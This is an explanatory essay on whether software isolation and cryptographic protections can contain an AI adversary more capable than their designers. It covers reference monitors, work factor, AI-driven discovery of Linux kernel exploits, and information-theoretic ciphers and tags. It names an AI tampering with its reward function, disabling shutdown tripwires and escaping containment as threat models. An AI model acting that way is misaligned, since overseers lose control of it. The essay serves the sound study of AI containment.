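# Whether software isolation can hold against a resident adversary more capable than its designers

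## What does software isolation promise, and what is a resident adversary?

Software isolation keeps a program from reading, changing or reaching anything outside the space its computer allots it. Most everyday computing depends on it. It stops one browser tab from reading passwords typed into another, and it lets a cloud company rent the same physical machine to two competitors at once. The *isolation boundary* is the hardware and software that control what an isolated program can read, change or reach.

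Engineers designed these boundaries with faulty programs and human attackers in mind. A harder case is a program that is itself the attacker, is more capable than the people who built the boundary, and can reason about the whole machine it runs on. People disagree about whether any boundary could hold against such a program, and some of the disagreement seems to come from loose use of the words "hold" and "more capable".

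Anderson (1972) traced the problem of attack from inside to time-sharing in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Earlier machines served one user at a time, so their operators could keep secrets apart by running each job separately. From the mid-1960s, manufacturers sold systems that held several people's programs in memory at once, with only the operating system to keep them separate.

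### How a computer keeps programs apart

The simplest boundary needs very little hardware. Saltzer and Schroeder described one in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Memory can be pictured as a row of numbered cells. The processor has a special register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound, and a circuit checks every memory reference against them. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the running program can use cells 40,000 to 49,999, and an attempt to read cell 50,000 fails.

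This check would be useless if the program could load its own numbers into the register. The processor therefore also keeps a privileged state bit, and the instruction that loads the register works only when that bit is on. Ordinary programs run with it off. They can turn it on only through an instruction that in the same step transfers control to a supervisor program, at an entry point its designers chose in advance, so they never run their own code with the bit on. The supervisor keeps its table of bases and bounds in its own memory, where the same circuit protects the table from other programs.

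Modern machines keep this scheme but have several privilege levels instead of one bit. The supervisor has become the *kernel*, the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and separates programs from one another. The jump to a fixed entry point has become the *system call*, a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data over a network. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* treats each system call as a request that the operating system must authorise. This kind of separation depends on the processor and the whole kernel.

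A *container* bundles an application with the files it needs and uses features of the kernel to narrow what the application can see and do. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, describe how engineers have added one such feature after another, among them private views of the system and filters on system calls. But all the containers on a machine still share one kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let the program in one container into the others. Moore and Zenla call such escapes frequent and find that they usually involve a kernel flaw. (They work for a company that sells an alternative to containers, though the point about the shared kernel does not depend on their product.)

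A *hypervisor* is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel controls only the virtual machine it was already in, and must also break the hypervisor to reach another. Users of a virtual machine rely on the processor and the hypervisor, but the amount of code this involves varies a good deal. Xen, which Moore and Zenla build on, is a small program that can run directly on the hardware. KVM, a common alternative, is part of the Linux kernel, so its users must rely on that entire kernel too.

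An *enclave* is a region of memory and code that the processor protects even from the operating system around it. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that enclaves, and the "confidential" virtual machines that extend the idea to a whole operating system, guard their contents against privileged code such as a cloud provider's hypervisor. Their users rely on the processor and on whatever software they have put inside. Unlike containers and hypervisors, which mostly protect the surroundings from the program, an enclave protects the program inside it. It therefore does little to protect outsiders from a suspect program inside, but it may do a lot to protect something valuable inside from a suspect program outside.

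Designers can stack these mechanisms, but Ghosn and colleagues argue that each extra layer repeats work that another layer already does and adds code that has to be correct. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) makes a similar point about designs that use the security features of Arm processors to protect individual containers. These designs need highly privileged software, and an attacker who compromises that software can use its privileges.

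### What has to work, and where an attacker can push

These mechanisms differ partly in their *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as all of a system's protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Calling a component "trusted" means that the protection fails if the component fails, not that the component is trustworthy.

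The *attack surface* is every point where the isolated program can affect code or hardware outside itself. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines it a little more widely, as any point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The attack surface and the trusted computing base can differ greatly in size. A hypervisor might accept only a few dozen kinds of request from a virtual machine but have a million lines of code behind them. An attacker has fewer places to start when the attack surface is smaller and fewer mistakes to find when the trusted computing base is smaller.

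Anderson's panel wanted to know what a protection mechanism would have to be like before anyone could certify it as secure. Its answer was the *reference monitor*, a component that compares every access by any program with a table of permissions. The rows of the table list the users and programs that make requests, the columns list the files, devices and programs that they might want, and each entry gives the kinds of access allowed, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

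1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The reason for the first is plain, since an attacker who can alter the checker can alter its answers. The second means that if some group of programs may skip the check, those programs have themselves become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements. The third is the demanding one. Unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system at all. In the second volume of the report Anderson put this more strongly, and equated "small enough" with being capable of proof. (seL4 is a modern kernel whose developers took that literally.)

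The panel thought testing by attack was no substitute, because hired attackers who get in reveal a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register much like the one above, but most of the operating system ran with the bounds check suspended, including the parts that read and wrote data on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. If GCOS III as a whole is counted as the checking mechanism, it broke the third requirement, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. As for the first requirement, several teams had already broken into the system.

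The reference monitor depends on Anderson's assumption that the hardware operates properly and physical security is adequate. Recent designs rely on much the same assumption. Ghosn and colleagues, for example, trust the hardware and leave physical attacks out of scope. They briefly mention the possibility of a *covert channel*, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of memory accesses.

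### The three promises, and for how long

Isolation "holds" when it keeps a promise, and it can make three, matching the three categories of security violation described by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Confidentiality* means that nobody reads information without authority. *Integrity* means that nobody changes it without authority. *Availability* means that nobody can stop authorised users from reaching it. Their examples of availability violations range from crashing the system to "firing a bullet into a computer".

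A system can keep one of these promises and break another. An intruder may be able to corrupt a file without being able to read it, or read it without changing it. Real systems also don't promise confidentiality, integrity and availability in full. Moore and Zenla count an attack as successful if the attacker sees information about containers in another virtual machine, but they exclude side channels, which are leaks through physical effects such as the machine's temperature, as "unavoidable on shared infrastructure". This exclusion deliberately limits their promise of confidentiality, but weakens integrity much less. Ghosn and colleagues include an attack on availability in their list of threats, in which a program hogs resources so that their owner cannot take them back.

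People also seldom want complete isolation, with no flow of information or control in either direction, because programs have to cooperate to be useful. Ghosn and colleagues describe isolation as an attempt to enforce least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the access its job requires. Isolation that follows this principle deliberately leaves the required access open.

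Anyone who claims that isolation holds must say what it promises and for how long. Someone could assess the claim that "no program in this virtual machine will alter the hypervisor's memory during a six-hour test", but not the claim that "this virtual machine is secure". Duration matters more for some promises than for others. Service can resume after a failure of availability, and the owner can sometimes restore a clean copy after a failure of integrity, if someone notices the failure. But no one can take back a leaked secret, so confidentiality may have to hold for decades after the program that threatened it has stopped running.

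### The attacker who is already inside

Anderson distinguished two kinds of attacker. An external attacker must first gain access to the system, and the panel thought defences against this were broadly adequate by 1972. A "malicious user" already has legitimate access and can write programs, so they can use the computer itself as a tool for the attack. Limiting what users could do, for instance by allowing only database queries, reduced the threat but didn't remove it, because they could still probe for flaws with nonsense commands and unexpected interruptions. The panel said the threat of a hostile agent among the users was what kept the Air Force from processing secrets of different levels on one machine, though people often dismissed the idea as paranoid.

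A *resident adversary* is an isolated program that itself attacks the boundary around it, with no human attacker behind it. Security engineers already design against hostile programs. Ghosn and colleagues assume an attacker who runs arbitrary code inside the boundary, and Moore and Zenla assume one with full control of the Linux kernel in its own virtual machine. These threat models do not specify how clever the attacker may be, and "more capable than its designers" could mean any of three things.

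The adversary may be more capable in *speed*, doing the same work as a skilled human attacker but faster and cheaper. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of four-letter passwords, which have 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that makes a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. The designers would understand the computer's attack and could have carried it out themselves, given the time.

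The adversary may be more capable in *discovery*, meaning that it finds flaws the designers cannot find. The flaw might lie in the way a hundred components interact, even though each is correct when examined alone. The designers would understand the flaw if they were shown it, but no realistic amount of searching would have led them to it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, relied on this distinction. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws come to light within the previous two years. They thought it probably feasible to find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, and worried about the rest. The line between speed and discovery is blurred, since people cannot in practice carry out a search that would take them ten thousand years.

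The adversary may also be more capable in *knowledge*, knowing mathematics or physics that the designers do not. The designers might then watch an attack succeed without understanding how it worked. A fast method for finding the prime factors of very large numbers, for example, would defeat some widely used encryption, however carefully programmers had written the code. Babcock and colleagues also mention speculation about computations that make a processor trigger unknown corner cases in physics. They concede that such attacks may seem unlikely and treat ordinary software flaws as more pressing.

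An adversary could have one of these advantages without the others, and a defence that fails against one may hold against another. For example, a password of forty random letters would withstand any foreseeable increase in guessing speed, but it doesn't help if the program that checks it has a flaw that lets the adversary bypass the check.

### A mind and its reward function

Suppose, for example, that a digital mind, a program with the general abilities of a mind, runs on a computer and can edit most of its own code. A small component on the same machine holds the mind's reward function, the rule that turns a record of what the mind has done into a score that guides its further learning. The mind must not alter this component, but it tries to, and it is more capable than the people who set up the machine.

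The component is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *protected subsystem*, a collection of programs and data that outside programs can use only by calling designated entry points. In the simplest version, the mind submits a record through a single entry point and gets back a number. The trusted computing base includes the component, the processor and whatever kernel or hypervisor separates the component from the mind. The attack surface includes the entry point, every system call open to the mind and every piece of hardware the mind shares with the component.

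Integrity is the most important promise here. The designers may not care whether the mind reads its reward function, so confidentiality could be unnecessary. Availability matters somewhat, since a mind that can starve the component of processor time can prevent it from giving low scores. The isolation must hold for as long as the mind runs, which might be years. Isolation does not promise that the mind will use the scores, since the mind could edit its own code to ignore them while the component stays intact.

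Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not help with any of this, because the attacker and what needs protecting are on the same side of the air gap. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that, in tests of advanced AI generally, physical disconnection does not protect the integrity of the tests or of the systems that monitor them. They suggested boundaries inside the container, which could keep an AI from disabling its "tripwires", the monitors that would shut it down for dangerous behaviour.

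There are two opposed views of how the example ends. One is that security has always depended on attackers having limited money, time and skill, so a boundary that people built will fail against a mind with more of all three than those attackers. Babcock and colleagues held a version of this view, and saw no reason to think that the products they had examined could ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

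According to the other, some protections do not work by making an attack more difficult, and greater ability does not help an attacker defeat them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that defeating many mechanisms by systematic attack "may be logically impossible", which leaves the attacker to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation.

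## Has isolation held only because attackers had limited money and skill?

The case for expecting the boundary around the reward function to fail is mostly an argument about cost, in four steps:

1. Ordinary boundaries contain flaws.
2. Finding a flaw and building an attack on it takes money, time and skill.
3. The boundary holds for as long as this expense is more than the attacker can pay, or more than the attack is worth.
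4. A much more capable attacker can do the same work for much less, so boundaries that held before will stop holding.

There was good evidence for the first step by 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and that in every case users could write programs that reached information they had no right to. The third step is based on the *work factor*, which compares the resources needed to get past a protection with those the attacker has. Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed this idea from analysts of physical security.

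The cost of cracking the four-letter password in their example is easy to calculate, because the attacker only has to try every possibility. The cost of finding a software flaw is less predictable, but its average can be calculated in a similar way. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. The attacker should expect to spend c/p to succeed once, so an attack worth V to them is worthwhile only when V is greater than c/p.

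Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give an example with real numbers. They work at Anthropic, and they had its model Claude Mythos Preview search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they turned up was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have picked out that run beforehand. With c at about $20 and p at one in a thousand, the work factor for a flaw that serious was roughly $20,000. (One success is a thin basis for estimating p.)

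Greater ability can lower c, by making each attempt cheaper, or raise p, by making each attempt more likely to succeed. It can also make up for a lack of skill in the person directing the search, so attackers' limited skill protects a boundary less when they can buy the skill they lack. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for ways to run code on a remote machine, and by morning had a complete working *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw to do something the system forbids.

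The comparison with V works less well for the mind with the reward function than for a thief who could spend the same money on something else. If the mind cares about changing its reward function more than anything else, it may keep trying no matter how much effort the attack takes. It could still run out of processor time, or fail to find a flaw before its owners switch it off. A defence that relies on making attacks harder therefore has to demand more time or computing power than such an attacker has, because it won't be enough to make the attack a poor use of them.

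### The limits of work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the work factor a minor place. After listing eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, they added it as one of two further ideas that apply "only imperfectly" to computers. They thought reliable estimates of how long an attacker would take to find a mistake in the implementation were "very difficult to make". Someone who claims that a kernel would cost a million dollars to break is therefore guessing about a search that nobody has carried out, and a new kind of searcher could prove the guess wrong by a wide margin.

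None of the eight principles depends on how rich or skilled the attacker is. A mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line (*economy of mechanism*). It should refuse access unless a rule grants it (*fail-safe defaults*), and it should check every access (*complete mediation*). It should remain secure when attackers know how it works (*open design*), which is especially important if the attacker can reason about the whole machine. Where possible, it should require two keys, held separately (*separation of privilege*). Each program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job (*least privilege*), and users should share as little machinery as possible (*least common mechanism*). The controls should be easy enough that people use them correctly (*psychological acceptability*).

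Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and following them tends to make flaws fewer and less serious. The cost argument is therefore stronger for a system that ignores them. The Linux kernel, for instance, has more than 40 million lines of code and serves every program on the machine, which is hard to reconcile with either economy of mechanism or least common mechanism.

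The best evidence of what a flaw used to cost comes from *bug bounties*, which companies and contests pay to people who report flaws. Many are for *local privilege escalation*, in which someone with an ordinary account gains *root*, or full administrative control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figures for what contests have paid for a Linux exploit of this kind, which are $20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN. Researchers who make a living from such contests presumably spend less than the prize on an average success, so a bounty is a rough ceiling on the work factor for the most efficient searchers. But some researchers enter for the reputation, and a criminal buyer might pay more.

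### Friction and hard barriers

In their discussion of Linux, Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack take more effort from those that rule it out. They suggest that engineers may have to reconsider protections that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections that work mainly by adding such steps to become considerably weaker, and hard barriers to remain important.

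Their account contains several examples of friction. A single kernel flaw often permits just one forbidden action, which is of little use while the other protections are working, so the attacker has to find and combine several. Mythos Preview did this in nearly a dozen Linux exploits, using up to four flaws at a time. It wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Keeping source code secret is another kind of friction, but the model could reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search it for flaws.

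Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers. W^X prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker can't simply write new code and run it. Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) puts the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory doesn't know which addresses to target. Yet they also report that Mythos Preview bypassed KASLR in the course of gaining root access.

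KASLR seems to belong nearer the friction end than they put it. It relies on keeping the kernel's location secret, and another flaw can reveal that location. KASLR may stop an attacker who has one flaw, but an attacker who can find two may only be slowed down. The base-and-bound check from the simplest kind of isolation does not depend on a secret. A program that knows the base, the bound and every detail of the circuit still cannot read a cell outside its range, provided the circuit works and the supervisor has loaded the right numbers.

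It is also hard to tell from a failed attack which kind of protection stopped it. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. Those layers may make the remote attacks impossible, or that model may just not have been capable enough to get past them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Someone who had tested Firefox only with the older model might easily have concluded that a hard barrier was stopping the attacks, when it was only friction.

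### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

A much larger search followed in October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a group of AI agents that look for flaws in the Linux kernel, build exploits for them and write *patches*, code changes that fix the flaws. The agents used an unreleased model, which ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies as GPT-6 Cyber.

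The target was a recent kernel, which Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes as a development version from mid-October. The test machines ran the standard desktop edition of a widely used Linux distribution with its usual protections on. To use the resulting exploits, an attacker would first need to run code on the machine as an ordinary user. A resident adversary already runs code on the machine, though the isolation around it may leave it with less access than an ordinary user has.

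Help Net Security gives the fullest account of the steps:

- One group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. This left about 7% of the code, or some 2.8 million lines.
- A second group read that code and within 12 hours reported 2,308 possible flaws.
- Other agents tried to trigger each one inside isolated virtual machines. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, about three quarters.
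- Agents that specialised in exploits then took the most promising flaws. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave root, and another 291 demonstrations that leaked information from the kernel.
- Many of the exploits used the same underlying flaw. After grouping them, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that mistaken analysis by the model accounted for only about 3% of the candidates that the agents failed to reproduce, so most of these were probably not false alarms. In sorting the exploits, OpenAI counted one flaw for each patch (iTnews, 2026), so the total of 948 would be somewhat different if the repairs had been divided differently.

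In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a *zero-day* (a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers) other than the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check on which flaw each exploit relied on. Its security researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. The 20 exploits had still broken the kernel's protection, so errors of this kind could inflate the number of flaws but would not cast doubt on whether the boundary had failed.

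The whole run cost $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits, or $1,279 for each distinct flaw, which OpenAI's researchers called an upper bound. A run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 flaws for $513,690, or $3,094 each. Three months later, the new run found more than five times as many flaws at less than half the cost per flaw, although kernel developers had strengthened the code in the meantime. Some of the gain may come from the newer model and some from changes in how OpenAI organised the agents.

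By the time the scan and the manual analysis had finished, after ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux. Another 43 had patches in staging, waiting to go in, and 299 more were under public discussion. That leaves 545, more than half, with no public sign of a repair at that point. OpenAI had written patches for these too, but it was sending its reports out in stages, beginning with the most serious flaws. (Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", though that alone would not mean that the flaws are running out.)

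All of these figures come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. TechRadar wrote that the report read like "guerilla marketing" for the new model. OpenAI did not name the model or the Linux distribution in the report, and withheld the details of ten exploitation techniques it believes are new. iTnews points out that outsiders cannot yet verify parts of the work.

Some of it has outside support. According to iTnews, contributors other than OpenAI had produced the 61 fixes and the 43 waiting patches, so other people had independently found at least 104 of the flaws, about one in nine. As early as May, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, said that different groups were reporting the same problems within days of one another. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes an exploit that gave root on several distributions and resulted from about an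 hour's search of the kernel with another firm's AI tool, Xint Code. The exact count of 948 is uncertain, but the basic finding, that AI agents can now find many such flaws cheaply, is very likely right.

### How far the price has fallen

A Linux flaw with a working exploit costs $1,279, about a sixteenth of the Pwn2Own prize and about a fifty-fifth of the TyphoonPWN prize. OpenAI also multiplied each prize by the 948 flaws in the collection to get a hypothetical total value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million. That total means little, because an attacker needs only one flaw and no contest would buy 948 at those prices.

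Even the comparison of single flaws is rough. A prize has to cover the researcher's time and all the searches that found nothing. The API figure also includes unsuccessful searches, but it leaves out the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. And $1,279 is an average from a run that cost over a million dollars, so that amount would not necessarily be enough to find one flaw.

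Google's kernelCTF programme pays bounties for exploits against a version of Linux with extra protections and a smaller attack surface. OpenAI tested its agents on an adapted copy, and they produced 21 privilege escalation exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. The programme had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of that type from all its entrants in 2026. Someone with tens of thousands of dollars could therefore apparently have matched most of a year's output from the programme's entrants in under five days.

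The 21 exploits cost about $1,570 each, only about a fifth more than the flaws in the October run, which is a smaller difference than one might expect given that the kernel's developers had deliberately made attacks harder. This fits the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that friction will lose much of its value, although a short run may have found the easiest flaws first. OpenAI estimates that the 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them, or roughly $71,000 each. If so, V was more than forty times c/p, and attacks on the kernel were no longer too expensive to be worthwhile.

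OpenAI advised defenders to treat an ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker in the near and medium term. This seems right for anyone who relies on an unpatched Linux kernel alone to contain a capable program. The same could apply to a container, since its boundary includes the kernel, though a container may block the program from reaching some of the kernel's flaws.

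Most of this seems to have come from speed rather than from finding things that people could not. Outside contributors found some of the same flaws, and bounty hunters were already producing exploits of the same type, more slowly. The ten new techniques are the exception. OpenAI showed them to outside experts on kernel exploitation, who had not seen them before. The experts could evidently understand the techniques once they saw them, so the advantage was in discovering them. Nothing in the study required mathematics or physics that the kernel's designers lacked.

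### Does the argument cover every boundary?

The kernel study is strong evidence that the cost of searching had been protecting Linux. The flaws were already there, and many of them stayed hidden until someone could search millions of lines cheaply. But every boundary depends on cost in this way only if every boundary contains flaws that an attacker could use, and the study cannot establish that. Linux is close to the most favourable target that a supporter of the cost argument could pick. OpenAI chose it for its scale and importance, and pointed to the broad attack surface that its system calls, networking and device drivers expose. Nobody has proved that the kernel as a whole is free of flaws, or is likely to.

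Lowering the cost of an attempt, c, makes a break-in cheaper if the attempt's chance of success, p, is even slightly above zero. If p is zero, no amount of spending makes the attack succeed, so lowering c makes no difference.

A boundary's past record doesn't settle whether p is small or zero, because a boundary that nobody has broken might have no usable flaw, or it might have a hundred that nobody could afford to find. Cheap search begins to distinguish these cases. Linux has now turned out to be the second kind, and so have some products that engineers use to put another layer around programs. OpenAI recommends such layers, including a tool called gVisor, but iTnews notes that the company's own tests found flaws in gVisor too. A more revealing experiment would aim the same agents, with the same budget, at a small component whose developers claim to have proved it correct. A flaw there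 would support the cost argument much more than another hundred flaws in Linux would.

People who believe in firm limits sometimes describe security only in terms of cost to the attacker. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their work for the research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for safeguards based on limits of computation, information theory and physics that would bind even a superintelligence. They imagine an AI trying to intercept a message between two people, who add stronger defences as the AI becomes more capable. The last defence is a cipher that no amount of computing can break if the two people use it properly. Yet Vermeer and Heitzenrater sum up practical security as "deliberate cost imposition" and concede that perfect containment may never exist.

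These positions are compatible if we distinguish the cipher from the system around it. The cipher makes working out the message from the intercepted text impossible, not just harder, so the AI must try another route, such as stealing the key or deceiving one of the two people. The system still has a work factor, which is the resources needed for the easiest way around the cipher. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry when they warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

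So the cost argument is more persuasive about whole systems than about single mechanisms. Even for a whole system, it applies only if there is some way around the isolation mechanism, and some systems have far fewer possible ways around than others. A desktop computer with a network connection, a browser and a careless owner has many, while the component that holds the reward function could have very few.

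Making the component small reduces the number of flaws but probably doesn't remove them all. OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in about 2.8 million lines, roughly one for every 3,000 lines, counting only the flaws they could turn into root access. At the same rate, a component of 10,000 lines would contain three or four. Careful programmers might do several times better and still leave one, which is enough for the mind. The cost argument would stop applying only if the designers showed that the component had no flaws, as Anderson's panel demanded of a reference monitor. That may be feasible for 10,000 lines but is hard to imagine for 40 million.

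## Which protections do not depend on the attacker's ability?

Some protections do not depend on the attacker's ability because they reduce an attack to guessing something random that the attacker hasn't seen, like the result of a fair coin toss. Better reasoning doesn't improve such a guess, although it does help an attacker find an existing flaw in 40 million lines of code.

In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that harm from a superintelligent adversary has to be made impossible, since trying to prevent it is not enough and no AI can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Defending a boundary this way requires a proof that limits an attack's chance of success. Cryptographers have had a few such proofs for decades.

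### Secrets that no reasoning can recover

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. *Kerckhoffs's principle*, as usually stated now, is that a system should be secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design applies the same idea to computers. Relying only on the key's secrecy is also practical, because owners can replace a stolen key in seconds, whereas a new design may take years.

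Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open how well the key protects the message. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, protects it completely. The sender numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds a random key number to each letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. With the key 5, 20, 11, the message YES becomes DYD.

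Someone who intercepts DYD can try every key. The key 5, 20, 11 gives YES, but the key 16, 24, 5 gives NAY. Each of the 17,576 possible three-letter messages has exactly one key that turns it into DYD, and because the sender chose the key at random, every key is equally likely. If the interceptor thought beforehand that YES was 70% likely, they should still think so afterwards. A faster computer would only list the 17,576 possibilities sooner. Cryptographers call this *information-theoretic security*, meaning the protection provably holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

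For perfect secrecy, a one-time pad needs a random, secret key as long as the message, and the sender can use the key only once. If the sender uses it twice, anyone can subtract one *ciphertext* (encrypted message) from the other, and the key cancels out. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no better cipher can remove the need for long keys.

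In 1979 Adi Shamir found a way to split a secret among several people, with the same kind of proof that it is secure. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is mod 13, which keeps only the remainder after division by 13. The owner picks a random number, say 4, and uses the line 7 + 4x. Three people each receive one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 and 3, where the values are 11, 2 and 6. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the secret, which is its value at x = 0. Someone who has only the first point learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, exactly one line passes through that point. A thief needs the points of at least two people, however intelligent the thief is. By using curves instead of lines, the owner can require any number of points.

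### Forging a message tag

The one-time pad provides confidentiality but not integrity. If YES is encrypted as DYD, an attacker who changes the first letter of the ciphertext to E changes the decrypted message to ZES, without knowing the key. To detect such changes, the sender can attach a *tag*, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key.

One simple tag uses a prime number p (in this section p is no longer a probability) and a key made of two random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1. For a message m, which is also a number below p, the tag is

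t = a·m + b mod p

The receiver knows a and b too, recomputes the tag, and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

Suppose that p is 7, a is 3 and b is 5. The message 2 gets the tag 4, since 3 × 2 + 5 is 11, which leaves 4 after division by 7. An attacker who sees this pair wants to forge a tag for the message 3. They don't know a, but for each possible a they can work out the only b that fits:

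| a | b that fits the pair | Tag for the message 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |

All seven rows are equally consistent with what the attacker has seen, and each gives a different tag, so the attacker can do no better than guess.

The same argument works for any prime p. After the attacker sees one valid pair (m, t), each possible a matches exactly one b, which is t − a·m. The correct tag for a different message m′ is t + a·(m′ − m). Because m′ − m is not zero and p is prime, each value of a gives a different tag, so all p tags remain equally likely. A single forgery attempt succeeds with probability 1/p, and a failed one rules out only one value of a. The chance that at least one of q attempts succeeds is at most q/p.

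Let p be 2¹²⁷ − 1, a 39-digit prime. An attacker who made a trillion attempts a second for 30 years would make about 9.5 × 10²⁰ attempts, and the chance of even one success would be about 6 in 10¹⁸. In practice the chance would be far smaller, because the attacker can test a guess only by submitting it to the receiver, who could stop listening after ten failures.

However, the sender can't safely tag two messages with the same a and b, because that gives the attacker two equations in two unknowns, which anyone can solve. The sender can keep a but needs a new random b, about 16 bytes, for each message. Sending one message a second for 30 years would use about 15 gigabytes of key, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

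### Ciphers that a new algorithm could break

Most cryptography in daily use offers a weaker guarantee, called *computational security*. *Cryptography* (Stinson, 1995) defines a system as computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations. But people can only count the operations of the best algorithm they know, and a better one may exist.

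The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a key. Its smallest version, AES-128, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who tried a trillion a second for 30 years would test about 3 in 10¹⁸ of them. This figure covers only trying keys one after another, so it is a much weaker claim than the similar figure for the message tag, which covers every possible method of forging a tag.

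Nobody has proved that AES can't be broken much faster than by trying every key. Mathematicians would have to settle the P versus NP question before they could prove that ciphers of this kind resist every fast algorithm. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes that question as whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them. Computational security therefore holds against an adversary whose only advantage is speed, but might fail against one that knows more mathematics.

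AI systems have recently begun finding new mathematics of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message). HAWK is built on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and NIST was considering it as a quantum-resistant standard. It had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices.

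The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that the symmetry reduces stealing a key to a standard problem, finding the shortest step between points in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions. For a small version, HAWK-256, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to recover its strength, and would lose much of its appeal. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), HAWK stopped being a candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

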